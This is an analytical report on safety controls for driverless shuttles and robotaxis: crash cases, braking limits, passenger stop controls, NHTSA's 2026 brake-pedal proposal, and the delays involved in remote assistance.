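In both serious incidents in 2021, a person was at least partly in control. On 26 August a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, at a crossing in Tokyo's Paralympic village. BBC News' *Tokyo 2020* reports that he wasn't seriously injured but had to withdraw from an event because of cuts and bruises.

Toyota first said that the shuttle had stopped at a T-junction and was about to turn under the operator's manual joystick control, according to Electrek's *Toyota suspends all self-driving vehicles at Paralympic Games after collision with athlete* (2021). Toyota (2021) later described the sequence in more detail. The shuttle detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator judged that it was safe to continue, set the shuttle moving again, and then began to slow it manually. Its sensors detected an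 approaching pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator also applied the emergency brakes. The shuttle hit the pedestrian before it stopped completely.

So it was the operator who decided to restart the shuttle, but both the operator and the automatic brakes acted to stop it. Toyota doesn't give the shuttle's speed or the time between detection and impact, so we can't tell from its account whether the automatic brakes acted as early as they could have. Toyota also blames the junction, which had no traffic signals and only two guides, who could not watch every pedestrian and vehicle.

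Toyota responded by giving operators control of acceleration, slowing and stopping. It also added crew members and made the shuttles' warning sounds louder, and the number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20. Extra people could well help at a busy crossing. Giving the operator control of the speed is a less obvious remedy, because an operator had decided that the junction was safe.

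The crash in Whitby, Ontario, on 16 December 2021 was much more serious. A shuttle left the road and hit a tree, badly injuring the 23-year-old attendant, who was driving and alone on board. Global News reports that police concluded the shuttle was in manual mode, and that this had disabled the systems meant to prevent collisions in automated mode. Durham Region Transit (2022), which ran the bus route the shuttle served, said the attendant was expected to recover fully.

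Manual mode may also have allowed a higher speed. Local Motors, which built the Whitby shuttle, also made the Olli 2.0, which Toronto chose for its own trial. The City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Case Study* (2022) gives the Olli 2.0's top speed as 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode. A person who took over could therefore drive twice as fast, which would quadruple the braking distance. If the Olli 2.0 worked like the Whitby shuttle, that person would also be driving without the automated protection.

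Letting an operator overrule false obstacle detections makes sense, because a cloud of steam could otherwise leave a shuttle stuck in traffic. But that doesn't require switching off every safety system in manual mode. A lower speed limit and automatic braking that the operator can cancel would keep some protection. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had a similar weakness, because the car's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) was off while Uber's system drove.

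### How hard can a shuttle brake before passengers fall?

Harder braking protects people in front of the shuttle but endangers those inside it. The table shows what happens when a shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph, the speed in Columbus, begins full braking 1.5 metres from a pedestrian.

| Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 2.1 s | 3.4 m | Hit at about 5 mph |
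| 3 m/s² | 1.1 s | 1.7 m | Hit at about 2 mph |
| 5 m/s² | 0.6 s | 1.0 m | Not hit |

At 20 km/h, a shuttle stops in 10.3 metres if it brakes at 1.5 m/s² and in 3.1 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s². The choice of braking rate matters far more at higher speeds.

Krašna, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport*, tested how well 24 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 34, kept their balance on a sled that accelerated without warning. The volunteers stood without holding on and wore a harness that caught them after they had moved about 1.3 metres.

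The sled accelerated in only one direction, so the results need some interpretation. When a vehicle brakes, a passenger facing forwards pitches forwards. The same thing happens to someone facing backwards when a vehicle accelerates, so the tests with backward-facing volunteers are the best guide to what happens to a forward-facing passenger in a braking shuttle:

| Peak acceleration | Time to reach the peak | Took at least one step | Fell into the harness |
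|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 4.4 s | 96% | 9% |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.4 s | 100% | 21% |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 100% | 22% |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.8 s | 100% | 88% |

In the strongest of these tests, the sled reached 3.1 metres per second (about 7 mph), so the volunteers went through nearly the same change of speed as the passengers in Columbus. The results suggest that most people standing without a handhold would fall if a shuttle braked from that speed at 3 m/s², and braking at 5 m/s² would presumably be worse.

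Krašna and colleagues point out that handrails help a great deal, and none of their volunteers could use one. But the volunteers were young and healthy, and the researchers skipped the harder tests for six of them for safety reasons. Older passengers are more likely to fall and get hurt in hard braking, according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. Krašna and colleagues' results support earlier recommendations to keep acceleration and braking on public transport below 1.0 to 1.8 m/s². That limit is sensible for routine driving, but a shuttle travelling at 7.1 mph would need about three metres or more to stop within it.

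Seated passengers can tolerate considerably more. In *Kinematic analysis of an unrestrained passenger in an autonomous vehicle*, 18 volunteers sat in an EasyMile shuttle that braked at 4 m/s². Their bodies swung forwards, and the greatest force on the head came after the shuttle had stopped, when their backs hit the seat again. The highest score on a standard measure of neck injury risk was 1.63, against an injury threshold of 15.

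These volunteers were between 22 and 54, faced forwards, sat with their backs against the seat and knew that the shuttle would brake at some point. The passenger who fell in Columbus may have been in a less stable position. Only friction keeps an unbelted passenger who isn't bracing from sliding off a flat seat. If the friction coefficient between clothing and seat is 0.4, the passenger starts to slide when the shuttle brakes at about 3.9 m/s², and on a smooth plastic seat gentler braking could be enough. The experiment shows that hard braking is unlikely to injure the neck of a healthy adult who stays seated, but it doesn't rule out passengers falling from their seats.

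Research on city buses suggests that shuttles should brake hard in genuine emergencies. In *Bus Safety Standard AEB*, the British transport research organisation TRL finds that automatic emergency braking (AEB) can cause more passengers to fall, but that almost all of the added risk comes from false activations. TRL concludes that letting the system brake as hard as the bus can would give the best outcome.

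This makes sense because a real emergency is rare, and the harm to a pedestrian is usually much greater than the harm to a passenger who falls. The argument is somewhat weaker for a shuttle at 7 mph because a collision at that speed is less likely to kill, but a heavy vehicle can still knock someone down and run over them. The best compromise is probably to brake hard for a person close ahead and gently for a lost satellite signal or a minor steering error. Seat belts make both kinds of stop safer.

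### What makes operators intervene

Hardly any shuttle trials have published how often their operators took over or pressed the emergency stop. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week trial that carried about 1,500 older and disabled passengers between two residential communities and a medical centre. The manufacturer refused to release the shuttle's operating data, so the paper relies on what the operators observed and explains why they intervened but not how often.

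Many sudden stops were unrelated to any danger on the road. The shuttle located itself partly by satellite, and could brake hard when it lost the correction signal that made its position accurate to a few centimetres. It also braked for steam from manholes, sometimes stopping and starting repeatedly until the operator drove it through. Once, it planned a faulty path back to its route and swerved by nearly 45 degrees, almost throwing the operator off the seat.

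One stop threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries, even though the passenger was holding a support ring. Passengers on ordinary public transport fall about 0.3 to 0.5 times per million passenger-kilometres. Zhong and colleagues count at least 2,800 passenger rides. If each had been five kilometres long, that would be 14,000 passenger-kilometres, with about 0.007 expected falls at the higher rate. A single fall can't establish a reliable rate, and trials without falls attract less attention, but the comparison gives some reason to think these stops are more dangerous than ordinary bus travel.

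Operators also took over to get around parked cars and roadworks, and at some junctions they decided when it was safe to move off. These interventions kept the service running, but most of them weren't emergency stops.

The operators' working conditions made it harder to respond quickly. They sat on a seat without a backrest, and the screen showing the satellite connection was above their heads, so they couldn't easily watch both it and the road. When the shuttle returned to automated driving, it might brake hard or turn sharply unless it was within three metres of its route and pointing within ten degrees of the right direction.

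Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, took more care over its operators when it ran two Navya shuttles on campus from 2018. Conductors learned when to use the emergency stop. They also practised manual driving at least every three months, a practical answer to Bainbridge's warning that skills fade when people mostly watch. Their shifts lasted about four hours, three of them on the route, because supervising the shuttle could make them tired or bored. Mcity also told campus bus drivers not to follow the shuttles too closely, because the shuttles could stop quickly.

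Drivers behind a shuttle may also misunderstand why it has stopped. *Safety Considerations Associated with Driverless Shuttles*, a study for Minnesota's transport department, found that drivers in Rochester overtook a shuttle that was giving way to pedestrians more often than they overtook other vehicles. Drivers were almost 40% less likely to make a dangerous pass when a text or picture message signalled the stop than when hazard lights did. An emergency stop button that signals the stop only with hazard lights, as in the Las Vegas shuttle, could therefore encourage a driver to overtake just as a pedestrian is crossing in front of the shuttle.

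### Shuttles with no operator on board

The most favourable figures come from a manufacturer, EasyMile. Its *The road is there to share with driverless shuttles* describes a ten-month trial on a 600-metre route, with passengers on board and a supervisor watching remotely. Neither the passengers nor the supervisor stopped the shuttle or pressed an emergency stop button.

EasyMile attributes around half of the shuttle's unexpected automatic stops to people behaving in ways it would not expect in ordinary traffic, such as stepping out to catch the shuttle or test its reactions. It attributes another quarter to pedestrians trying to cross without warning. The company doesn't explain the remaining quarter or say how many stops there were, how far the shuttle drove or whether any passengers fell.

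The absence of button presses is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare emergencies. If the shuttle had made 10,000 trips without a press, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about three presses per 10,000 trips. Passengers may also have needed the button but not pressed it, because they didn't notice a danger or weren't sure they were allowed to.

EasyMile says it has since deployed more than ten remotely supervised services, but it gives no intervention figures for them. No operator that ran shuttles without staff on board in 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such figures either. This is a serious gap, because a trial with an attendant can't show what passengers would do alone.

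There also appears to be no study of how many injuries emergency stop buttons prevent. An estimate would need the same kind of simulation as for takeovers by safety operators, and a count of any falls the stops caused. For now, the case for the button is that it can work when the driving software fails and that it costs little. Those are good reasons to fit one, but they don't show how much safer it makes passengers.

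## Should passengers be able to stop a vehicle that has no driver?

Passengers should always have a way to stop a driverless taxi, but in most situations the vehicle should choose where. A shuttle travelling at 7 mph (11 km/h) can stop almost anywhere without much danger to the traffic behind it, whereas a driverless taxi may be on a motorway at 100 km/h. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles that people never drive, without requiring any other stop control.

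### When would a passenger need to stop the car?

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper on driverless ride-hailing vehicles, gives fire in the cabin, a threat of violence between passengers, and events such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge as reasons for an unscheduled stop. If the road ahead is clear during a fire or a threat of violence, outward-facing sensors would detect nothing wrong, although the consortium notes that a vehicle with suitable cabin sensors might recognise the danger and stop by itself.

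Passengers may also notice that the car has misread the road. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some entered freeway construction zones, as Thubron reports in *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*. A passenger can recognise a row of cones as well as any driver, but only if they are looking. Someone reading a phone in the back seat won't prevent a collision that is two seconds away. A stop control is useful mainly when a danger lasts long enough for a passenger to notice it, understand it and find the control.

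In a widely reported case in Arizona around the end of 2024, a Waymo car taking a man to the airport kept circling a car park while he asked a support worker on the phone to make it stop. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes. The car was moving slowly and avoiding obstacles, so almost any working stop control would have ended the problem safely. Waymo's cars have an on-screen button that passengers can use to request that the car pull over, but a dizzy passenger who is already talking to the company may not think of it.

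Stopping does not help in some other emergencies. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car waited because they were blocking it, but she needed it to leave. In Phoenix in January 2026, a Waymo car ended up on light-rail tracks, and its passenger got out and hurried away. Pressing a stop button at that moment would have kept the car on the tracks.

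The UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025) gives a better idea of how often stopping would be the right response. Transport charities and other organisations helped choose six emergencies that were common, likely or especially worrying to future passengers. Researchers then simulated them in a virtual driverless taxi. The second and third columns below give an assessment of what a stop control could add in each emergency.

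| Simulated emergency | Would a stop control help? | What else the passenger needs |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian tries to open the door at a red light | No, the taxi has already stopped | Locked doors and a way to leave |
| A fellow passenger falls ill | Sometimes | Medical help, perhaps at a new destination |
| The taxi misses its stop | Yes | A safe place to get out |
| Flooding and a barricade block the road | No, the taxi has already stopped | Advice or a new route |
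| The taxi catches fire and the doors stay shut | No, the taxi has already stopped | A door release that works without power |
| Another vehicle hits the taxi from behind at a red light | No, the taxi has already stopped | Advice on whether to get out |

A stop control would help in at most two of the six. The study wasn't designed to test stop controls, and a real fire may well start while the car is moving, so this figure doesn't estimate how often one would help. But it suggests that a button that only stops the car would leave passengers without help in many of the emergencies they fear. They also need to be able to open the doors and contact a person.

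### How much does it matter where the car stops?

The main argument against giving passengers an immediate emergency stop is that it may leave them in a traffic lane. Driving on to a safer place takes longer. The table compares hard braking at 8 m/s², a controlled stop in the lane at 3 m/s², and driving on, assuming the safer place is 200 metres away in town and a kilometre away on the motorway.

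| | From 50 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in the lane | 2 s (12 m) | 3.5 s (48 m) |
| Controlled stop in the lane | 5 s (32 m) | 9 s (129 m) |
| Driving on to a safer place | 17 s (200 m) | 41 s (1,000 m) |

Waiting 41 seconds is a minor hardship for a passenger who feels sick, but it could be far too long for one in a cabin filling with smoke or beside a violent stranger.

Hard braking saves only a few seconds over a controlled stop, and it is much more dangerous for the people behind. Suppose a driver is following a robotaxi at 100 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or about 42 metres. The driver takes 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights, Green's typical figure, then brakes at 5 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs about 112 metres to stop but has only 90, and hits it. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the car behind has 170 metres and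 stops easily. But the robotaxi is then stationary in a motorway lane, where drivers who arrive later may hit it.

Accidental presses, pranks and panic make this worse because they could easily outnumber real emergencies. In an invented example, a million trips include ten emergencies in which an immediate halt would prevent an injury, and 500 needless presses. If more than one in 50 needless halts injured someone, immediate halts would cause more injuries than they prevented. The share is probably well below that in slow city traffic, but it might not be on a motorway. The objection to an immediate stop is therefore strong on fast roads and much weaker on quiet streets.

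### Choosing between a button, a call and a pedal

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that driverless ride-hailing vehicles have a stop control that is reasonably accessible and always available to passengers. When someone uses it, the vehicle should first look for an immediately available place outside the traffic lanes. If there is none, it should come to a controlled stop in its lane. It could then switch on its hazard lights, warn the passengers about passing vehicles and wait until the fleet operator authorises it to move. A vehicle that may stand there for a long time should be able to remain stationary even if it loses power.

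The consortium calls this an emergency stop, but it is a passenger stop request. By contrast, ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, gives the stop command priority over every other function. That makes sense for a saw, which is nearly always safer at rest, but a car may stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
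|---|---|---|
| Immediate emergency stop | Can work when the driving software has failed | May halt the car in fast traffic and throw unbelted passengers forward |
| Passenger stop request | Usually ends in a safer place | Slower, and relies on the driving software |
| Call to staff | A person can judge the situation and send help | Needs a connection and someone free to answer |
| Brake pedal | Familiar, with adjustable force | Within reach of one seat only, and easy to press by mistake |

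The most serious problem with a passenger stop request is that it relies on the automated driving system's perception of the road. The consortium assumes that the vehicle maintains "situational awareness" while it carries out the request, which is reasonable if the emergency is inside the cabin. But if the passenger asks to stop because the car has driven into a construction zone it doesn't recognise, the software that failed to recognise the zone has to choose a safe place to stop in it.

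A two-step control could cover both cases. One press would send a passenger stop request. Holding the control for a few seconds would order a controlled stop in the lane through separate electronics, like the units that read the emergency buttons in Continental's prototype shuttle. On a fast road, those electronics would need to steer as well as brake, because a car stopping from 100 km/h at 3 m/s² travels 129 metres and could be on a bend. A frightened passenger might hold the control down immediately, so the second step shouldn't use full braking unless there is an obstacle ahead.

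A call to staff works best alongside a stop control. A remote employee can calm people, send an ambulance or explain that the car has stopped for a good reason. But the man in the car park kept circling even with someone on the phone. What a call can achieve also depends on how much power staff have over the vehicle, and how much they should have is a separate question.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, another industry group, published a best practice in 2020 on what it calls "passenger-initiated emergency trip interruption". The broader term is better because the passenger often needs to end the trip and get out, not just stop the car.

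### How trains and coaches handle the same problem

Railways have let passengers demand a stop for more than a century, but they have moved away from braking immediately. On modern European trains, pulling the alarm normally alerts the driver, who has about ten seconds to acknowledge it before the brakes apply automatically. A driver who acknowledges it can take a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping. If the train is just leaving a platform, the brakes apply immediately, because someone may be caught in a door and the platform is a good place to stop.

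The derailment at Eschede in Germany on 3 June 1998 shows the danger of relying on staff alone. A passenger saw a piece of a broken wheel come up through the floor of a high-speed train and went to find the conductor, who wanted to inspect the damage before stopping. The train derailed before anyone pulled the emergency brake, and 101 people died. The passenger could have pulled the brake himself, but people often look for someone in charge when they should act. This is an argument for telling passengers plainly that they may use the control.

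Japan has a closer precedent on the road. Its transport ministry issued guidelines in 2016 for systems that stop a vehicle when the driver collapses, and the manufacturer Hino began selling coaches with such a system in 2018. Passengers can trigger it by pressing a switch near the front. The coach then waits about three seconds before braking, so that a driver who is well can cancel the stop.

On trains and Japanese coaches, a professional can cancel a passenger's press of the stop button, so a needless press does no harm. If the professional does nothing, the vehicle stops. A driverless taxi has no professional on board, but a remote employee could do this job, provided that the car still stops when the connection fails or nobody answers.

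The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open the harder question of whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop once it has begun. Cancelling would quickly correct an accidental press, but it would also let an attacker cancel a victim's request, and the car can't easily detect which of them is pressing. Staff who can see and hear the cabin are better placed to decide, which would be a good reason to let passengers cancel only for a very short time, perhaps a second or two.

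### Can every passenger find and use the control?

Measures that discourage misuse of a stop control can also exclude people who need it. The consortium suggests warning labels, a control that takes two motions, and careful placement. A blind passenger can't read a printed label, and someone with weak hands may be unable to lift a cover and then turn a handle. A button too high for a small child may also be too high for a wheelchair user. The consortium asks developers to consider accessibility and calls for research on which deterrents work, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

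Charging passengers for deliberate abuse would exclude fewer people than making the control harder to use. Railways fine people who pull the alarm for fun, and ride-hailing companies could do the same, since they usually know who booked the trip and many have cameras in the cabin. The consortium also recommends immediate feedback, either a spoken message or a slight slowing of the car. This reassures someone in danger that the car is responding and alerts a passenger who has leaned on the button by accident. Offering both kinds of feedback would serve deaf and blind passengers.

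The Department for Transport study is among the few that put disabled passengers into these situations. Its 91 participants came from the English Midlands and included ten children, as well as people with physical, hearing and vision impairments. Each person went through three of the six emergencies in a virtual-reality headset, either alone or in a group of four. The scenes lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the researchers repeated them so that people had time to respond. Participants said aloud what they would do and discussed it afterwards.

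It concludes that a passenger's first task is to recognise that something is wrong. In an ordinary taxi, the driver usually notices the problem, judges how serious it is, and decides whether to pull over or call for help. In a driverless taxi, passengers depend on the vehicle's alerts, and some will miss an alert that is only visual or only audible. A human driver may also help a wheelchair user out of the vehicle, which a stop control can't do.

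The study was qualitative, so it shows what people thought they would need but doesn't measure how many of them could find an unfamiliar stop control or how long they took. People are also likely to be calmer with a moderator in the room than alone in a real fire. Researchers could test this directly by putting people in an unfamiliar robotaxi without instructions, giving them a reason to stop it, and timing them. The test would have to be fairly large, because even if 60 out of 60 people succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. A separate estimate for blind passengers would need a similar number of blind participants.

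### The American proposal to drop the brake pedal

US law currently requires a brake pedal even in a car that no person will ever drive. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 135 (FMVSS 135), which dates from 1995, requires light vehicles to have foot-operated service brakes. Manufacturers who want to leave out required controls generally need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year, according to Thubron. Removing the pedal requirement would help companies such as Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, and Tesla, whose Cybercab has no traditional controls.

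On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to limit the pedal requirement to vehicles with manual driving controls. In the summary of its notice, NHTSA says the change would lower costs "without detriment to vehicle safety". Stopping distances would stay the same. In vehicles without manual controls, on-board systems would have to operate the brakes. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a system that could receive braking commands only from outside the vehicle would not qualify.

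Part of NHTSA's reasoning is that a passenger might press the brake pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system. This is a fair objection to a pedal, because a foot resting in the wrong place could stop the car in traffic, and pressing the pedal to the floor would cause hard braking that endangers the vehicles behind. Most robotaxi passengers today also sit in the back, where they can't reach the pedal.

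Under NHTSA's proposed amendment to the federal brake standards, a manufacturer could comply without giving passengers any control for stopping the vehicle. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a footnote in which the agency takes "no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct a vehicle to stop, or on how the vehicle should respond. In a passage sent to Jalopnik for *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers*, NHTSA says it expects manufacturers to provide some means of doing so, and expects the means to vary between them, but this expectation isn't binding.

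NHTSA's earlier analysis is a good argument against leaving this open. *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) gives three purposes for a foot brake: to leave the driver's hands free to steer, to let the driver press harder than a hand control would, and to ensure that every driver knows where the brake is. Only the third matters much to a passenger, since someone who takes a Waymo car one day and a Zoox the next may have to find a different control in an emergency. NHTSA also recognises in the 2019 notice that required equipment can have safety benefits beyond its original purpose, such as a wing mirror that shows a parked driver whether it is safe to open the door, and that it must consider these benefits before removing the equipment. Letting someone other than the driver stop the car seems to be such a benefit.

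Under the proposal, stopping distance in a driverless vehicle would be measured from the moment the system sends the electronic braking command, Crowell & Moring explain. The time between a passenger's request and that command would not count, so a car that drove on for a minute after the request could still pass the test. The proposal would also require a brake fault warning visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively thinks passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. A passenger who learned during a trip that the brakes were faulty would have good reason to ask the car to stop, but the standard would not guarantee a way to ask.

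NHTSA plans to deal with passenger stops through its power to investigate defects and, later, through performance standards for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* confirms that it is developing these standards separately. Investigating defects is reasonable for faults that show up often but less suitable for a control that people rarely need. Years could pass before a serious failure reveals a poor design, and by then thousands of vehicles might have it.

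The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run driver licensing and vehicle registration in the United States and Canada, objected on these grounds. AAMVA (2026) wants NHTSA to set concrete requirements for how the on-board brakes and passenger stop controls work together before letting manufacturers remove the pedal. It also wants vehicles to keep manual brakes that passengers, firefighters and police can use in an emergency.

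The demand to settle how a passenger stops the car is stronger than the demand for a pedal. Settling it would not require much delay, and the 2019 consortium paper offers an obvious starting point. A pedal is a poor tool for a passenger who can't reach it or steer the car. First responders may still need a physical way to control a vehicle that has lost power or stopped responding, but that could be something other than a pedal.

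The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of American transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. TTD (2026) argues that the government should set enforceable standards for driverless vehicles before it adapts existing ones to suit them, and relies mainly on cases in which such vehicles interfered with emergency crews and construction sites. Those cases support setting standards for driving behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether a passenger should have a pedal. The letter doesn't propose another stop control.

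In comments before the 2019 notice, many in the industry asked NHTSA to delete the reference to a foot control, while some safety advocates wanted standards for the driving system first. More recently, nearly forty organisations and individuals answered a broader NHTSA request about outdated rules, and some of them described manual control requirements as an obstacle to automated vehicles, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, argues in Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis* that requiring manual controls in a vehicle nobody will drive "doesn't make any sense".

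The same article wrongly treats the pedal requirement as already gone. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up of the agency's work published on 19 November, mentions no final brake rule. Until the agency issues one, vehicles without an exemption must still have the pedal.

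### What the European and UN rules require

The European Union has already settled the question that NHTSA left open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles and remains in force, with amendments up to March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it requires these vehicles to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, much like the passenger stop request in the 2019 consortium paper. Manufacturers are free to design the control, so passengers may find a different one in each make of vehicle.

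The EU rule also requires that after a crash the vehicle be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that it resume driving only once an operator, on board or remote, has approved, according to a summary by the French transport ministry's infrastructure and mobility department, DGITM (2022). Requiring an operator's approval would also suit a stop that a passenger has requested, because a car that drove off as soon as its sensors found the road clear could carry someone away from the help they had stopped for.

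The United Nations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA published its proposal. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will be UN Regulation No. 185 and cover cars, buses and lorries. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. They have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

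The UN regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer would presumably have to show how passengers can get help or end a trip in foreseeable emergencies, such as a cabin fire. How strict this requirement is will depend on the authorities that review the safety cases.

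The United States does not apply UN Regulations. But the UN forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, at the same session, and carmakers in the United States, Canada, China, Japan, the EU and the UK support the new framework, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer that sells the same robotaxi in Europe and America will have to fit a passenger stop request for the European version, so a US requirement should add little to its costs.

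## What should remote staff, police and firefighters be able to override?

Remote staff can't prevent a sudden collision, because the car travels too far in the time it takes for the video to reach them, for them to react and for their command to reach the car. They can approve a route, hold a stopped car where it is or keep a whole fleet out of a street, because those decisions can wait several seconds or longer. Police and firefighters need a quick way to move a driverless vehicle that is blocking them.

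### How remote staff help a vehicle

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Six replied that their staff advise the vehicles but don't drive them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a strict version, in which staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless lorries.

Motional's letter to the senator describes how remote assistance usually works. A robotaxi meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a busy drop-off point, stops and asks for help. A remote agent sees the surroundings and the car's plan, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The car checks the road again and moves only if it judges the manoeuvre safe.

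Waymo sends each car's request to an available agent certified for that kind of request, rather than having agents watch particular cars. The exchange usually lasts seconds. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before the agent answers.

A remote driver sits at a workstation with a steering wheel and pedals and watches live video from the vehicle. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows remote driving. Its staff may take over as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

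### Why a remote driver brakes too late

*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes two delays in remote driving: the time the video takes to reach the operator's screen, and the time the command takes to reach the vehicle. The operator's own reaction time comes between them:

t_total = t_video + t_reaction + t_command

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, gives figures for Motional that fit this formula. Information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but its figures show what would happen if someone tried it over such a connection.

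The table uses the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. It uses Green's reaction times of 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver and 0.7 seconds for one who expects to brake, and assumes braking at 8 m/s².

| Who brakes | Total delay | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised driver in the car | 1.5 s | 21 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h |
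| Surprised remote driver | 1.88 s | 26 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |
| Driver in the car who expects to brake | 0.7 s | 10 m | Stops in time |
| Remote driver who expects to brake | 1.08 s | 15 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h |

The connection adds 0.38 seconds, or about five metres of travel, which is enough to turn a safe stop into a collision for a driver who was ready to brake.

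Better connections have a limited effect because most of the delay is human. *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) demonstrated round trips of under 50 milliseconds for live video over an ordinary mobile network. Even with that connection, the surprised remote driver would need about 1.55 seconds and would hit the pedestrian at about 42 km/h.

Ordinary video systems are also slower than that. In 100 measurements over a 5G network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found an average delay of 202 milliseconds from camera to screen, and concluded that remote driving was safe only below 20 km/h. Delays can also be much longer than average. May Mobility's connection normally takes 100 to 140 milliseconds in one direction but can take 500, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres.

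All of this assumes the remote driver is already watching. An agent who first has to receive a request and look at the scene needs several seconds, and the car covers about 70 metres in five seconds. The car therefore has to do its own emergency braking, and Waymo says its requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions.

Remote driving is much safer at low speed, but the delay can still cause a collision. During the same 1.88-second delay, a car travels 1.7 metres at 2 mph and 8.4 metres at 10 mph, Tesla's limit. If someone steps out five metres in front of a car at 10 mph, a surprised remote driver will hit them. The car's own braking should stay on while a remote person drives, for the same reason it should have stayed on in the shuttle at Whitby.

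The office of Senator Edward J. Markey is also worried about delays in remote assistance, and notes that the connection to Waymo's staff in the Philippines takes 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. This difference matters much less than it would for remote driving, because the car is usually stopped or moving very slowly, and an extra tenth of a second is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to understand the picture. It matters more that the scene may change during those seconds, so the car has to check again before it acts on the advice.

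### How much help do the vehicles need?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only useful staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents were in the Philippines. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

These figures limit how much help the cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet makes about 400,000 trips in that time. Even if every agent worked without a pause, they could spend no more than about one minute and 45 seconds on each trip, on average. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for them to answer several short questions on every trip.

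None of the seven companies told the senator how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argues that little can be learned about its system from the raw number, since the car usually works out the answer before a person responds. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the senator's question about how often human input changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo declined to answer that too, citing trade secrets.

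Motional disclosed slightly more. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that the cars have learned to handle those obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell. The senator's original letter cites a 2021 report that a former Waymo operator intervened about 30 times a day, but that report is too old to describe today's cars.

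On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. The office accepted that remote staff aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. The case for disclosure is still strong, because a regulator can't judge whether one agent for 43 cars is enough without knowing how often the cars need help.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

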